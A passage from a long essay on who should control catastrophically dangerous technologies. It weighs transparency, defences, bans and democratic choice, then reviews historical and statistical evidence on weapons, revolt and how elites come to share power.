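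The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that equal visibility does not produce equal power. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), he gives the example of a police officer who asks for someone's identification. The officer can look the person up in databases, open a record or add the name to a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the person no comparable power. Schneier suggests treating existing power as an exponent applied to new information. If two people each learn twice as much, the one with an exponent of 1 becomes twice as powerful and the one with an exponent of 3 becomes eight times as powerful, so equal disclosure would widen the gap between them. He therefore wants openness for governments and privacy for everyone else.

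Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, accepts that the powerful gain more from information, but says that they gain even more from secrets. Free societies have coped by setting elites against each other, such as regulators against companies, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations, which raises their common exponent. Brin asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to watch. He thinks elites would write the definition and exploit every exception. Most people, he says, behave well without supervision, as diners in an open restaurant do, because anyone who leans over to eavesdrop would be seen.

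A case that Schneier describes supports both his view and Brin's. In 2005 New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, who had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. A teenager with a cheap device had exposed a policeman's lie, as Brin would hope, but the recording helped only because a court was willing to act on it. People who film the guards of a weapons laboratory will still lose to them unless some institution can overrule the guards.

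Shame keeps order in Brin's restaurant, but it is unlikely to restrain someone who plans to kill everyone in the room. Mutual surveillance only protects against the apocalyptic residual if it reveals an attack early enough to stop it. Millions of curious neighbours might notice a large building project, but they are unlikely to notice a few days' work with ordinary-looking laboratory equipment. Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that even the American government's mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks.

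Openness can also spread dangerous knowledge, because if everyone can inspect a laboratory closely enough to see what it is making, some of them may learn how to make it. Exposure can also bring persecution. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* raises the problem of people the majority will not tolerate. Brin's book argues that exposing the faults of the intolerant is the best weapon against them. That may embarrass hypocrites, but it will not stop a majority proud of its intolerance. If persecution radicalises its victims, as Ćirković suggests, the residual will grow.

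Nielsen looks for a compromise in what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while giving very strong guarantees of ordinary liberties. He has no design for it yet, but he sees plenty of room for improvement because existing surveillance systems rarely have outside oversight or divide the work among people with different motives. Such a system would be an egalitarian answer only if the people it watched could check and correct it.

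### Nobody has the technology

If a dangerous technology is prohibited for everyone, no one has to find good holders or fear bad ones. Prohibition may also be popular. Buterin ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would prefer a monopoly on a very dangerous technology or a ten-year delay for everyone. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever monopolist he proposed. But the people who answer his polls aren't representative of humanity, and a delay is easier to accept than a permanent ban.

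Cremer and Kemp think researchers dismiss bans too quickly because they assume technology advances regardless of what anyone decides. Their example is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and it seems to have discouraged further research. This shows that states can give up a military technology, but perhaps not one they believe would win a war. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly built an enormous programme to make them.

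Buterin also worries about cheating, and argues in *d/acc* that whoever cheats most will get ahead unless a totalitarian power enforces a halt. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far but does not expect such strategies to work forever. Abolition also makes cheating more rewarding, because the owner of the world's only bomb could become the most powerful person alive, while one extra bomb hardly matters in a world with thousands.

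Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If inspectors can discover a forbidden project early, ordinary police or soldiers may be enough to stop it, so nobody needs the banned weapon. The enforcers still have superior force, but not the means to end civilisation. But if the cheat already has a working weapon, the enforcers may need one too, which would bring back the mixed society. Even then, that weapon would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

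*d/acc* describes one way to limit the enforcers' privileges. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a weekly permit. The permit would cover every chip at once, so nobody could secretly exempt a favoured company or army. Buterin intends this for a temporary pause, and it would work only as long as no one could manufacture chips that ran without the permit. Weapons that people can make from common materials can't be disabled centrally in this way.

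A ban can also apply to a dangerous capability instead of a whole technology. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that Buterin praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking skills out of a model's training data. He thinks discriminating among users could create second-, third- and fourth-class citizens, and that discriminating among uses is much less harmful. Leaving the skills out gives everyone the same restricted model, though the company could still build an unrestricted one.

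### Who should decide?

Choosing among these answers means deciding which risks to take, and Cremer and Kemp argue that this decision should be democratic. They criticise the study of existential risk for relying on a small group with unusual values, including the belief that humanity should pursue the most advanced technology possible. They give three reasons for wanting ordinary citizens to deliberate in assemblies and approve policies before governments adopt them.

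The future of humanity concerns everyone, so excluding people from decisions about it requires very good reasons. Democracies should also make fewer mistakes. Cremer and Kemp rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems better than a less diverse group of more accurate individuals. Finally, voters can restrain extreme measures, since they are unlikely to approve a policy that might kill them. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war.

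Cremer and Kemp are most persuasive when they warn about the alternative. Governments often use emergencies to escape ordinary limits on their power, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". One of their examples is the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which they trace to the threat of sudden war. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. The powers did not necessarily cause the deaths, because weak governments may both use more emergency powers and handle disasters badly.

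The argument about better judgment is weaker. In Hong and Page's model, everyone has the same goal and differs only in how they look for solutions. Cremer and Kemp, however, start by observing that people disagree deeply about which futures are good. Diversity may still help a group notice dangers, but the model is not evidence that it will resolve a conflict of values.

Voters have not always been a reliable safeguard either. An elected American government built the first nuclear weapons in secret, and voters have tolerated large arsenals for decades since. Cremer and Kemp would fairly answer that secrecy and presidential control are failures of democracy, but anyone proposing more democracy has to explain how it would overcome them. A national electorate may also accept risks that fall mainly on foreigners. Some decisions are too urgent for an assembly, and a full public debate about a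 simple method of mass killing would make the method public.

Above all, a vote binds only people who respect it or can be forced to comply. Democratic approval could make a ban or a surveillance system more legitimate and harder to abuse, but it would not stop a person who wants everyone dead. Cremer and Kemp offer only a way to choose and control defences against such people.

### Which answer suits which technology?

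| Answer | What the technology has to be like | Could work for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the weapon | Each use does limited damage, and the user is easy to identify | Spears and hunting rifles | Pathogens that can kill millions |
| Everyone has defences | People can block the attack without knowing exactly what it will be | Many airborne diseases, attacks on software | A nuclear explosion in a city |
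| Everyone can watch | Preparations are slow and visible, and seeing them does not teach the method | Uranium enrichment plants | A virus made in a small laboratory |
| Nobody has it | Cheating is hard to hide, and ordinary force can stop it in time | Large-scale weather modification | Bombs made from glass and batteries |

Universal possession therefore suits almost no dangerous technology. The other answers can be combined. For engineered pathogens, a society might ban the most dangerous experiments, let outsiders monitor orders for synthetic DNA, and filter the air in case someone releases a pathogen anyway.

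How safe this would be depends on how many people can attempt an attack. If each of these three layers independently stopped nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. If 8,000 people each tried once, about eight would succeed. If only ten people had the skill to attack and each tried once, the chance of even one success would be about 1 per cent.

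## Does control of weapons decide who rules?

In the *Politics*, Aristotle linked how a city fought to who governed it. Cavalry favoured oligarchy because only the rich could keep horses. Light infantry and warships favoured democracy because they depended on poorer men. Many later writers have held some version of this view, arguing that cheap weapons produce equality when many people have them, while costly weapons held by a few produce hierarchy. If they are right, a mixed society will drift towards rule by its holders, whatever its laws.

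Weapons could affect who rules in two ways. People with good weapons can resist their rulers, and rulers who need many soldiers may have to offer them something in return. These often happen together, but one can happen without the other.

### Hunting weapons and the rule of the strongest

A male chimpanzee gains power through strength and alliances, and he is very hard to kill. The primatologist Richard Wrangham described several cases in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes without killing him. Even a sleeping chimpanzee wakes up and fights back. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm argue that lethal weapons ended this kind of rule among the ancestors of modern humans (*Zoon politikon*, 2019). A weak man with a spear can kill a strong one, especially by surprise, so strength no longer protected a bully and leaders had to persuade people instead.

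The anthropologist James Woodburn had noticed something similar in 1982 among living hunter-gatherers who store little food. Every man owns hunting weapons, and nobody can reliably protect himself against an ambush. Woodburn thought this was a powerful leveller, because a man who became too rich or too domineering put himself in danger. These hunter-gatherers had no sovereign, although Hobbes thought this kind of equality made one necessary.

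Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist and one of the three who proposed the weapons hypothesis, calls hunter-gatherers' arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy", meaning that the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They warn and punish a man who threatens or kills others in the group. If he continues and ostracism fails, they choose someone to kill him, usually one of his close relatives. Boehm searched 339 detailed studies of hunter-gatherers and picked out 150 societies that seemed most like those of the late Pleistocene, before farming. He coded 65 of these, from around the world, and found the same pattern in very different environments.

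Archaeological evidence shows that the weapons are old enough. At Schöningen in Germany, excavators found well-balanced wooden javelins, at least 200,000 years old, near the remains of more than a dozen butchered horses. But political behaviour doesn't fossilise, and Gintis and colleagues acknowledge that the skeletal record of human ancestors covers only about 500 individuals. They have to infer how these ancestors lived from apes and from recent hunter-gatherers, many of whom have had farmers and states as neighbours.

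The effect of weapons is also difficult to separate from the effects of everything else that made these groups unusual. Their members shared meat, helped to raise each other's children and depended on each other when ill or injured, which would all discourage bullying. Wild chimpanzees sometimes form large coalitions that banish or even kill a high-ranking male without using weapons. A bully can carry a spear too, so a spear helps his victims only if they are willing to act together or take him by surprise. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm himself stressed intention, arguing that people deliberately keep their societies equal because they disapprove of bossiness.

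Hunter-gatherers who accumulate wealth, such as boats, nets or large stores of food, have ranked clans and lineages even though they too have deadly hunting weapons. Gintis and colleagues explain that a rich man can pay allies and guards to protect him from his inferiors. If that is correct, weapons keep people equal only until somebody can afford guards. Wealth took a long time to have this effect, since states with a monopoly on force appeared only after at least a thousand years of settled farming.

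### Amateur and specialist weapons

The American historian Carroll Quigley applied the idea to all of Western history. *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (Quigley 1983) distinguishes "amateur" weapons, which are cheap and easy to use, from "specialist" weapons, which are expensive and hard to use. A weapon is cheap if an ordinary man can buy it with a year's savings or less, and easy to use if he can master it in weeks or months. When the best weapons are amateur, a minority cannot easily force a majority to obey. Quigley expects such periods to favour political equality, and periods of specialist weapons to favour authoritarian government.

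Quigley's ideal example is the United States around 1880. A Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver cost not much more than a hundred dollars, a sum most American men could get within a year, and he says no government had anything better. In Europe around 1100, the best weapons were the knight and the castle. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, and they required years of training.

| Period | Best weapons | Politics |
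|---|---|---|
| Stone Age | Amateur, to 3000 BC | Democratic, to 2500 BC |
| Bronze Age and early Iron Age | Specialist, 3000–600 BC | Authoritarian, 2500–500 BC |
| Early classical | Amateur, 600–400 BC | Democratic, 500–350 BC |
| Late classical, medieval and early modern | Specialist, 400 BC–AD 1780 | Authoritarian, 350 BC–AD 1830 |
| Later modern | Amateur, 1780–1917 | Democratic, 1830–1934 |
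| Contemporary | Specialist, from 1917 | Authoritarian, from 1934 |

The fit rests on only five changes of weapon, so it is weaker than it first looks. Political change followed the first after 500 years and the last after 17. Quigley attributes the shrinking delay partly to faster communications, but a theory that allows such different delays is hard to prove wrong. He admits that his table covers weapons more fully than organisation or morale, is mostly about the West, and omits the great mounted empires of central Asia.

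Scholars also disagree about which weapons belong in which class. Quigley says guns remained expensive and difficult to use for over four hundred years, but Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, say muskets required little training and trace mass armies back to them. Quigley treats the heavy infantry of ancient Greece as the citizen-soldiers of early classical democracies, but Aristotle thought heavy infantry suited an oligarchy because the rich were better able to serve in it. A historian with this much freedom to classify weapons can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

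Even 1880 is a poor example of cheap weapons bringing equality. Armies already had hand-cranked machine guns, and France had adopted an effective breech-loading cannon three years earlier. Revolvers were cheap, but American women could not vote in national elections. In the South, the same kinds of guns had helped white paramilitaries, who were better organised than their opponents, drive Black voters from the polls.

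The table's last row fits later events least well. Quigley died in 1977, before most of the dictatorships in southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe gave way to elected governments. By the end of the century there were far more democracies than in 1934, although tanks and jets were as expensive as ever.

George Orwell had stated much the same rule in "You and the Atom Bomb", an essay published in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. He thought that expensive weapons tend to produce despotism, but "when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Rifles had allowed peoples such as the Boers to fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Only a few states could afford atomic bombs, so he expected two or three superstates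 to divide the world between them. They would avoid using the bomb against each other, and their subjects would have no power to revolt.

Orwell also imagined an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, 74 years before Bostrom imagined one made from glass and a battery. Orwell thought such a bomb might have returned the world to barbarism, but might instead have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. The second outcome depends on people using the bomb mainly to resist governments, and Orwell did not consider the few who would use it for mass murder.

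The bomb has stayed with a small number of states, as he predicted, but this has not made their rulers as secure from their own people as he expected. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it collapsed in 1991.

### When rulers need soldiers

The price of a weapon can be a misleading guide to who rules, as it was in Athens in the fifth century BC. The city's main weapon was the trireme, a warship so expensive that Athens relied on its richest citizens to maintain the fleet. By Quigley's test, the trireme should have favoured oligarchy. But each ship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. These citizens owned no warships, but they had political influence because Athens could not fight without them.

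The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory on this kind of dependence in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His *military participation ratio* is the share of a society's population used for military purposes. He argued that a high ratio tends to reduce social inequality and a low one to increase it, because rulers have to take account of the people who fight for them. Quigley estimates that medieval Europe needed more than a hundred peasants to support one mounted fighter, which implies a ratio below 1 per cent. In the First World War, France mobilised about 8 million men from a population of about 40 million, a ratio of about 20 per cent.

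Andreski thought cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, but an army also has to transport and feed its conscripts. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studies the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It concludes that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century, and that weapons that could deliver explosives accurately from a distance made them less desirable in the late twentieth. It finds little evidence that the French Revolution, with its call for a nation in arms, was a turning point in how many people states mobilised. If mass armies helped to bring about democracy, then railways contributed to it too, along with the rifles that Orwell credited.

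Hariri and Wingender extend the argument to taxes. European rulers gave up some power to get money and men for their wars. Tanks and aircraft cost far more than muskets but cause far more destruction per dollar and per soldier. A modern ruler can therefore win a war with fewer soldiers and has less reason to bargain with the population.

But a ruler who needs soldiers does not have to give them a vote. Prussia had universal conscription for most of the nineteenth century and pioneered the breech-loading rifle, yet it weighted votes by the taxes people paid until 1918. Stalin and Hitler were dictators who commanded some of the largest armies in history. Rulers can also keep soldiers fighting with pay, plunder, patriotism or the threat of execution. And people can gain the vote without being conscripted, as women did in New Zealand in 1893. Andreski allowed for some of this by also classifying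 armies by how strictly they subordinated their members, so even in his theory a high ratio did not determine the outcome by itself.

### Measuring the effect

The problem with all these historical arguments is that the writer can choose the examples. The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender tried to avoid this in *Jumping the Gun* (2023) by tracing the spread of 29 military technologies across all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. The technologies, which governments could use against their own people, range from muskets to combat helicopters and include machine guns, artillery, tanks and fighter aircraft.

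A country's score is the number of these technologies it has adopted. A technology still counts after a better one of the same kind has replaced it, so an army with assault rifles also gets credit for all the earlier rifles. Each technology has the same weight, which is crude because a helicopter and a new type of musket are hardly equal. But most countries adopted the weapons in roughly the order they were invented, so the total gives a reasonable ranking.

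Rich countries tend to have both better weapons and more democracy, so a simple comparison would hide any harm the weapons do to democracy. Hariri and Wingender therefore compare a country's weapons with its economic development, measured mainly by GDP per person. They use the term "coercive imbalance" for cases where the weapons are more advanced than the level of development would suggest. In western Europe, weapons and the economy advanced together, often in the same factories. Krupp, for example, made both steel and guns. Elsewhere, rulers could import guns long before their countries had the industry to make them. The poorest countries now have weapons only a few decades behind the latest, although by some measures they are less developed than western Europe was two centuries ago.

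Among autocracies with similar GDP per person, those with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to become democracies as those with less advanced arms. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* reports that the yearly chance of a democratic transition is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed.

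That difference is large over a lifetime. Suppose a poorly armed autocracy has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year, and a well-armed one has a 0.7 per cent chance. Over 50 years, the chance of becoming a democracy at least once is 64 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second.

A correlation could still mislead, because rulers choose their weapons. A dictator who expects a revolt may buy more of them, which would make weapons look less effective than they are. A dictator who is secure for other reasons may have more money to spend on them, which would make them look more effective. Hariri and Wingender therefore used geography to find differences in weapons that did not come from a ruler's own situation. New weapons tend to reach a country sooner when its neighbours have them, so for each country they calculated how far other countries had adopted each technology,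 giving nearby countries more weight. They then estimated the effect on democracy using only the differences in weapons that this measure predicted.

The method, known as an instrumental variable, works only if other countries' weapons affect a country's chance of democracy solely through its own weapons. This condition is hard to meet because neighbours also share trade, wars and political ideas, and revolutions often spread across borders. Hariri and Wingender checked whether their measure was related to GDP, trade, interstate wars or smaller military disputes, and found no sign that it was.

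Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated the analysis for the Institute for Replication, which tests published social science. They reproduced the main findings from the original data and then tested how robust they were. Giving older weapons much less weight hardly changed the size of the effect, though some results became less certain. The findings also did not depend on any single country, decade or region.

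The check on geography was less reassuring. Sen and colleagues shuffled the geographical measure among the observations 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce relationships as strong as the real ones. This happened 21 times for interstate war, once for GDP per person, and never for trade or military disputes. The result suggests that the measure may be related to all four after all, in which case effects attributed to weapons may have other causes. Sen and colleagues are cautious about this result because they shuffled the finished measure instead of rebuilding it each time, which would have taken about ten days of computing. On balance, the link between advanced arms and durable autocracy is solid, but the evidence that the arms cause it is weaker.

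### How arms protect autocrats

Later data clarify how weapons might have this effect. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) expanded the records for the Correlates of War project, a widely used source of conflict data, and added armed drones. The published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles.

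Using the expanded data, Hariri and Wingender looked at what happened after popular resistance movements began in autocracies. Where the government's arms were less advanced than the median, after allowing for wealth and other differences, a movement raised the likelihood of democratisation by 15 percentage points one year later, and the likelihood stayed higher for several years. Where the arms were more advanced, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the idea that weapons work by defeating protesters or frightening them into staying at home.

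Over the whole period since 1816, the less advanced group had twice as many democratisations, but most of the difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. The two groups were more alike during the Cold War, and Hariri and Wingender suggest that the dynamics may have been different then. One possible reason is that the superpowers were propping up or undermining governments for their own purposes.

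Advanced arms also appear to reduce every other form of regime change except military coups. In any mixed society, then, a ruler with better weapons is safer from popular revolt but still vulnerable to a coup by the soldiers who use them.

The data set records only whether a government had a weapon, not how many. It also excludes equipment not designed to kill, even armoured personnel carriers, so it cannot measure how much informers, wiretaps or cameras contribute to repression. These can help a dictator arrest organisers in advance, in which case he may never need his helicopters.

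### Democracies with disarmed citizens

Many present-day democracies could hardly exist if control of weapons decided who ruled. Britain is a democracy, although its government has every tank, fighter aircraft and nuclear weapon, conscription ended in the early 1960s, and private citizens may own few kinds of gun. Japan is also a democracy and has even fewer guns. The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated that in 2017 Japanese civilians owned fewer than one gun per hundred people, while civilians in Yemen owned about 53. Yemen was then in a civil war, and an unelected armed movement controlled the capital.

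That movement, the Houthis, also casts doubt on Orwell's hope that simple weapons would help the common people. The political scientist Alexandr Burilkov points out in *The democratisation of asymmetry* that precision-guided missiles, which only powerful militaries once had, have spread to militias such as the Houthis, who have disrupted shipping in the Red Sea despite Western warships there. Advanced weapons have become easier to obtain since Quigley wrote. But the Houthis are an organised force with a foreign sponsor, and their weapons have not given ordinary Yemenis more say over who governs them.

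Democracies have been willing to buy the weapons that supposedly threaten them. Hariri and Wingender found that democracies adopted new arms about four and a half years sooner than other countries. Most of this lead disappears after accounting for wealth, military resources, war and the behaviour of neighbours, so democracy itself may not be the reason. But many countries have acquired advanced arms and stayed democratic.

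States have a strong reason to acquire advanced weapons. In 103 wars between states, attackers won 89 per cent of the time when their arms were more advanced than their target's, and 50 per cent when they were less advanced. Better arms were associated with more victories even after allowing for differences in material resources. A country that tried to protect freedom by limiting its army to rifles that its citizens could match would therefore risk losing its independence, unless other countries agreed to do the same.

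Defenders of the weapons theory have a partial answer to these counterexamples. Hariri and Wingender studied how autocracies become democracies, not how democracies survive. Most of western Europe gained representative government while rulers still needed large numbers of taxpayers and riflemen, and may have kept it after the need had passed. On this account, advanced weapons help preserve whatever government is in control when they arrive. The explanation fits Britain well but is weaker for countries such as Spain, Poland and South Korea, which became democracies in the 1970s and 1980s, when their armies already had tanks and jets.

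### How much do weapons explain?

Weapons change the odds of a successful revolt, sometimes greatly, but they do not determine the form of government. Wealth and organisation also matter. In the American South, organisation determined whom cheap guns helped. Boehm's hunter-gatherers would have remained under the control of bullies if they had not been willing to act together.

For a mixed society, this evidence suggests that a monopoly on force makes a successful revolt less likely, whether the rulers are good or bad. It may therefore matter a great deal who is in charge when a new weapon arrives, because they will be harder to remove afterwards. The evidence does not suggest that a free society must become a tyranny if a few of its members control the most powerful weapons.

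But nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional arms. A weapon that can kill millions endangers bystanders as well as any tyrant it is used against, and it is poorly suited to everyday rule. Quigley distinguishes weapons that can only kill from weapons that can also make people obey. A policeman can push a prisoner into a van with a baton and choose how hard to push, but he can do neither with a grenade. Nor can a government use a nuclear bomb to collect taxes or clear a square in its own capital. The bomb's holders still depend on the obedience of many police, clerks and soldiers who do not control it.

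The political scientist Adam Przeworski has said that scholars still do not know "why people with guns obey people without them". His question applies to dictatorships as well as democracies, because an ageing dictator could not defeat his own guards in a fight, and even a large arsenal would not help him if they stopped following his orders.

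## When do people without the technology accept the rule of those who have it?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume took up Przeworski's question in the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. He thought that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them, in the harshest military despotism and in a free republic alike. Hume wrote that the sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

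Hume thinks people accept their rulers because of three opinions. They may believe that the government benefits them and that no other they could easily get would be better. They may believe that their rulers have a right to power, usually because those rulers or their predecessors have held it for a long time. And they may believe that existing property rights are legitimate. Fear and hope of reward matter too, but Hume considers them secondary, because a tyrant is frightening only if other people obey him, or seem likely to.

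A government that every citizen hates can stay in power if each expects all the others to obey, because each then has a good reason to obey as well. Such a government can also collapse within days, once people discover what their neighbours really think.

A dangerous technology undermines Hume's premise that the governed have the force. Rulers still depend on opinion, though, because somebody has to operate the weapons. Hume says that a government is very secure if the people "who have the force in their hands" believe in its benefits, whatever everybody else thinks. A ruler who needs 100,000 soldiers has to keep a large part of the population on his side, while one who needs 50 technicians may have to persuade only them.

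### Creatures too weak to resist

People without the technology might be in the position of the creatures Hume imagines in *Of Justice* (1751). These creatures are rational and live among humans, but they are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. Hume concludes that we would owe them "gentle usage" but not justice. They could own nothing we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we did to them. Hume would not call this arrangement a society, because he thinks a society requires some degree of equality.

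The conclusion follows from his theory that justice consists of rules people keep because the rules are useful to them. If one side has nothing to fear from the other, it gains nothing by keeping them. The theory could accurately predict how the strong will behave, even though many readers will reject it as an account of what people owe each other.

Hume's own examples suggest that he was too optimistic in expecting the powerful to treat the powerless gently where justice does not restrain them. He says that Europeans' great superiority over the "Indians" tempted them to think they stood above these people as humans stand above animals, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He adds that men are strong enough to tyrannise women wherever they unite, but that women commonly break up the alliance by charm and persuasion and come to share men's rights. This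 greatly overstates women's position, since a married woman in Hume's Britain could own very little. But people without force probably do fare better when those who have it are divided or have personal ties to them.

### What a revolt is worth

Most societies fall between Hume's two cases, because a revolt might succeed but could easily fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and destroys a fraction d of the society's output. The people get the remaining 1 − d if they win and nothing if they lose, so their expected share is p(1 − d). If they already receive at least that share of output, they gain nothing on average by revolting.

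| Chance that a revolt succeeds (p) | Share needed if it destroys 10% of output | If it destroys 30% | If it destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 35% | 5% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

With d at 0.3, the holders must leave the people 35 per cent of output when a revolt has an even chance of success, but only 3.5 per cent when its chance is one in twenty. Better weapons reduce that chance, so the holders can keep society stable while leaving the people less. The last column is for holders who would rather devastate the country than lose it. Doing so would ruin them too, so the people may not believe the threat.

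The threat of punishment can let the elite prevent revolt without sharing any output. Suppose defeated rebels suffer harm that they consider as bad as losing a tenth of the society's output. A revolt is then worth p(1 − d) − 0.1(1 − p). If d is 0.3, that value is zero when p, the chance of success, is 12.5 per cent. If p is any lower, revolt would leave people worse off on average, even if they currently receive nothing.

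Holders may still have reasons to share. Some may be generous. If they need workers, they have to keep them alive and fit, which may take much more than 3.5 per cent of output. Workers who can strike may get even more. If the holders would lose 40 per cent of output in a strike, they would be better off conceding any smaller amount, even if the workers had no chance in a fight. But the workers lose this leverage if the holders can replace them, for instance with machines.

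### Promises to share

People who receive a generous share may still revolt if they expect to lose it later. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this commitment problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, even though the elites could expect doing so to raise their taxes.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. A revolution always succeeds (p = 1), but the damage it does varies. In quiet years it would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. In a crisis, which happens each year with probability q, enough would survive to make a revolution worthwhile. The elite can then either tax itself and hand over the money, or give everyone the vote and let the poor majority set the tax. Handing over money costs the elite less because it can stop paying when the crisis ends, while the model assumes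 it can never take back the vote.

Suppose output is 100 a year. The poor receive 30 in a quiet year and 50 in a crisis year, when the elite pays them as much as it can. They would get 50 every year in a democracy, or 35 every year after a revolution, and they value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If there is a crisis every other year on average, the elite's payments make the poor as well off as a steady income of 41 would, and they accept the elite's rule. If there is one crisis a century, they are only as well off as they would be with a steady income of 32.2, which is less than they would get from a revolution, so they revolt unless they get the vote.

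Poor people who are well organised and often threaten revolution may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because they can trust the elite to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. The example is imperfect, because German men could already vote for a national parliament, although it could not dismiss the government.

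Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. The original has a single value of q at which the elite switches from giving the vote to giving money, but intermediate values of q are more complicated. In the example, suppose there is a crisis every twenty years. If the poor are sure of getting the vote in the next crisis, they will accept money in this one, which tempts the elite to delay. But if the elite always delayed, the poor would realise that the vote was never coming and revolt.

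The British record fits the general story fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, partly because of the First World War. Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

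The weakest assumption for a mixed society is that the vote is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Holders of a dangerous technology would still have their weapons after an election. Giving people the vote is a believable promise only if taking it away would hurt the holders, for example by causing a general strike.

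The people also have trouble making believable promises. When Acemoglu and Robinson shared the economics prize with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pointed out in its *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) that reformers may offer to compensate an elite for giving up power but have no incentive to pay once it has done so. Holders who would gladly exchange their weapons for a pension and an amnesty may therefore refuse, because they expect to lose both once they are defenceless.

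### When uprisings succeed

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences finds strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large numbers of people mobilise. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that the poor can threaten revolution most effectively when they have little income to lose by fighting, as in a recession. They lose that income only during the fighting, but if they win they benefit for many years. Downturns may also lead to reform by leaving rulers without the money to pay their supporters.

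*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that success rates had fallen since 2010, to under 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and about 8 per cent for violent ones.

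These figures show that an uprising can succeed without defeating the army, though they do not prove that nonviolence works better, because people may choose it where the government is already weak. Unarmed crowds win when enough officials, workers and police stop cooperating, as one would expect from Hume's argument. The value of p therefore depends on opinion as well as on weapons.

Hariri and Wingender's comparison of resistance movements suggests that weapons still affect whether a revolt succeeds. Such movements have succeeded less often recently, which reduces the share of output that rulers must leave to the people to prevent a revolt. If a revolt destroys 10 per cent of output, a drop in the chance of success (p) from 53 to 34 per cent reduces that share from 48 to 31 per cent.

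The revolt calculation probably understates how secure rulers are, because it treats the people as if they could decide together. One more rebel among a million hardly changes the chance of success but risks prison or death. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this difficulty by assuming that the winners can deny a share of the gains to anyone who stayed at home. That might work for confiscated land, but free elections also benefit people who took no risks to get them.

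### Giving up the contest

People may also submit because they have fallen too far behind to compete. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society of N families or groups that repeatedly fight over a fixed prize, such as public money. Power can mean weapons, connections or money for lobbying. It decays without upkeep, and building it quickly takes more resources per unit than building it slowly. A group with power x wins with probability e^(λx) divided by the sum of the same term for every group, where λ measures how strongly power affects the outcome. Each generation cares only about its own winnings.

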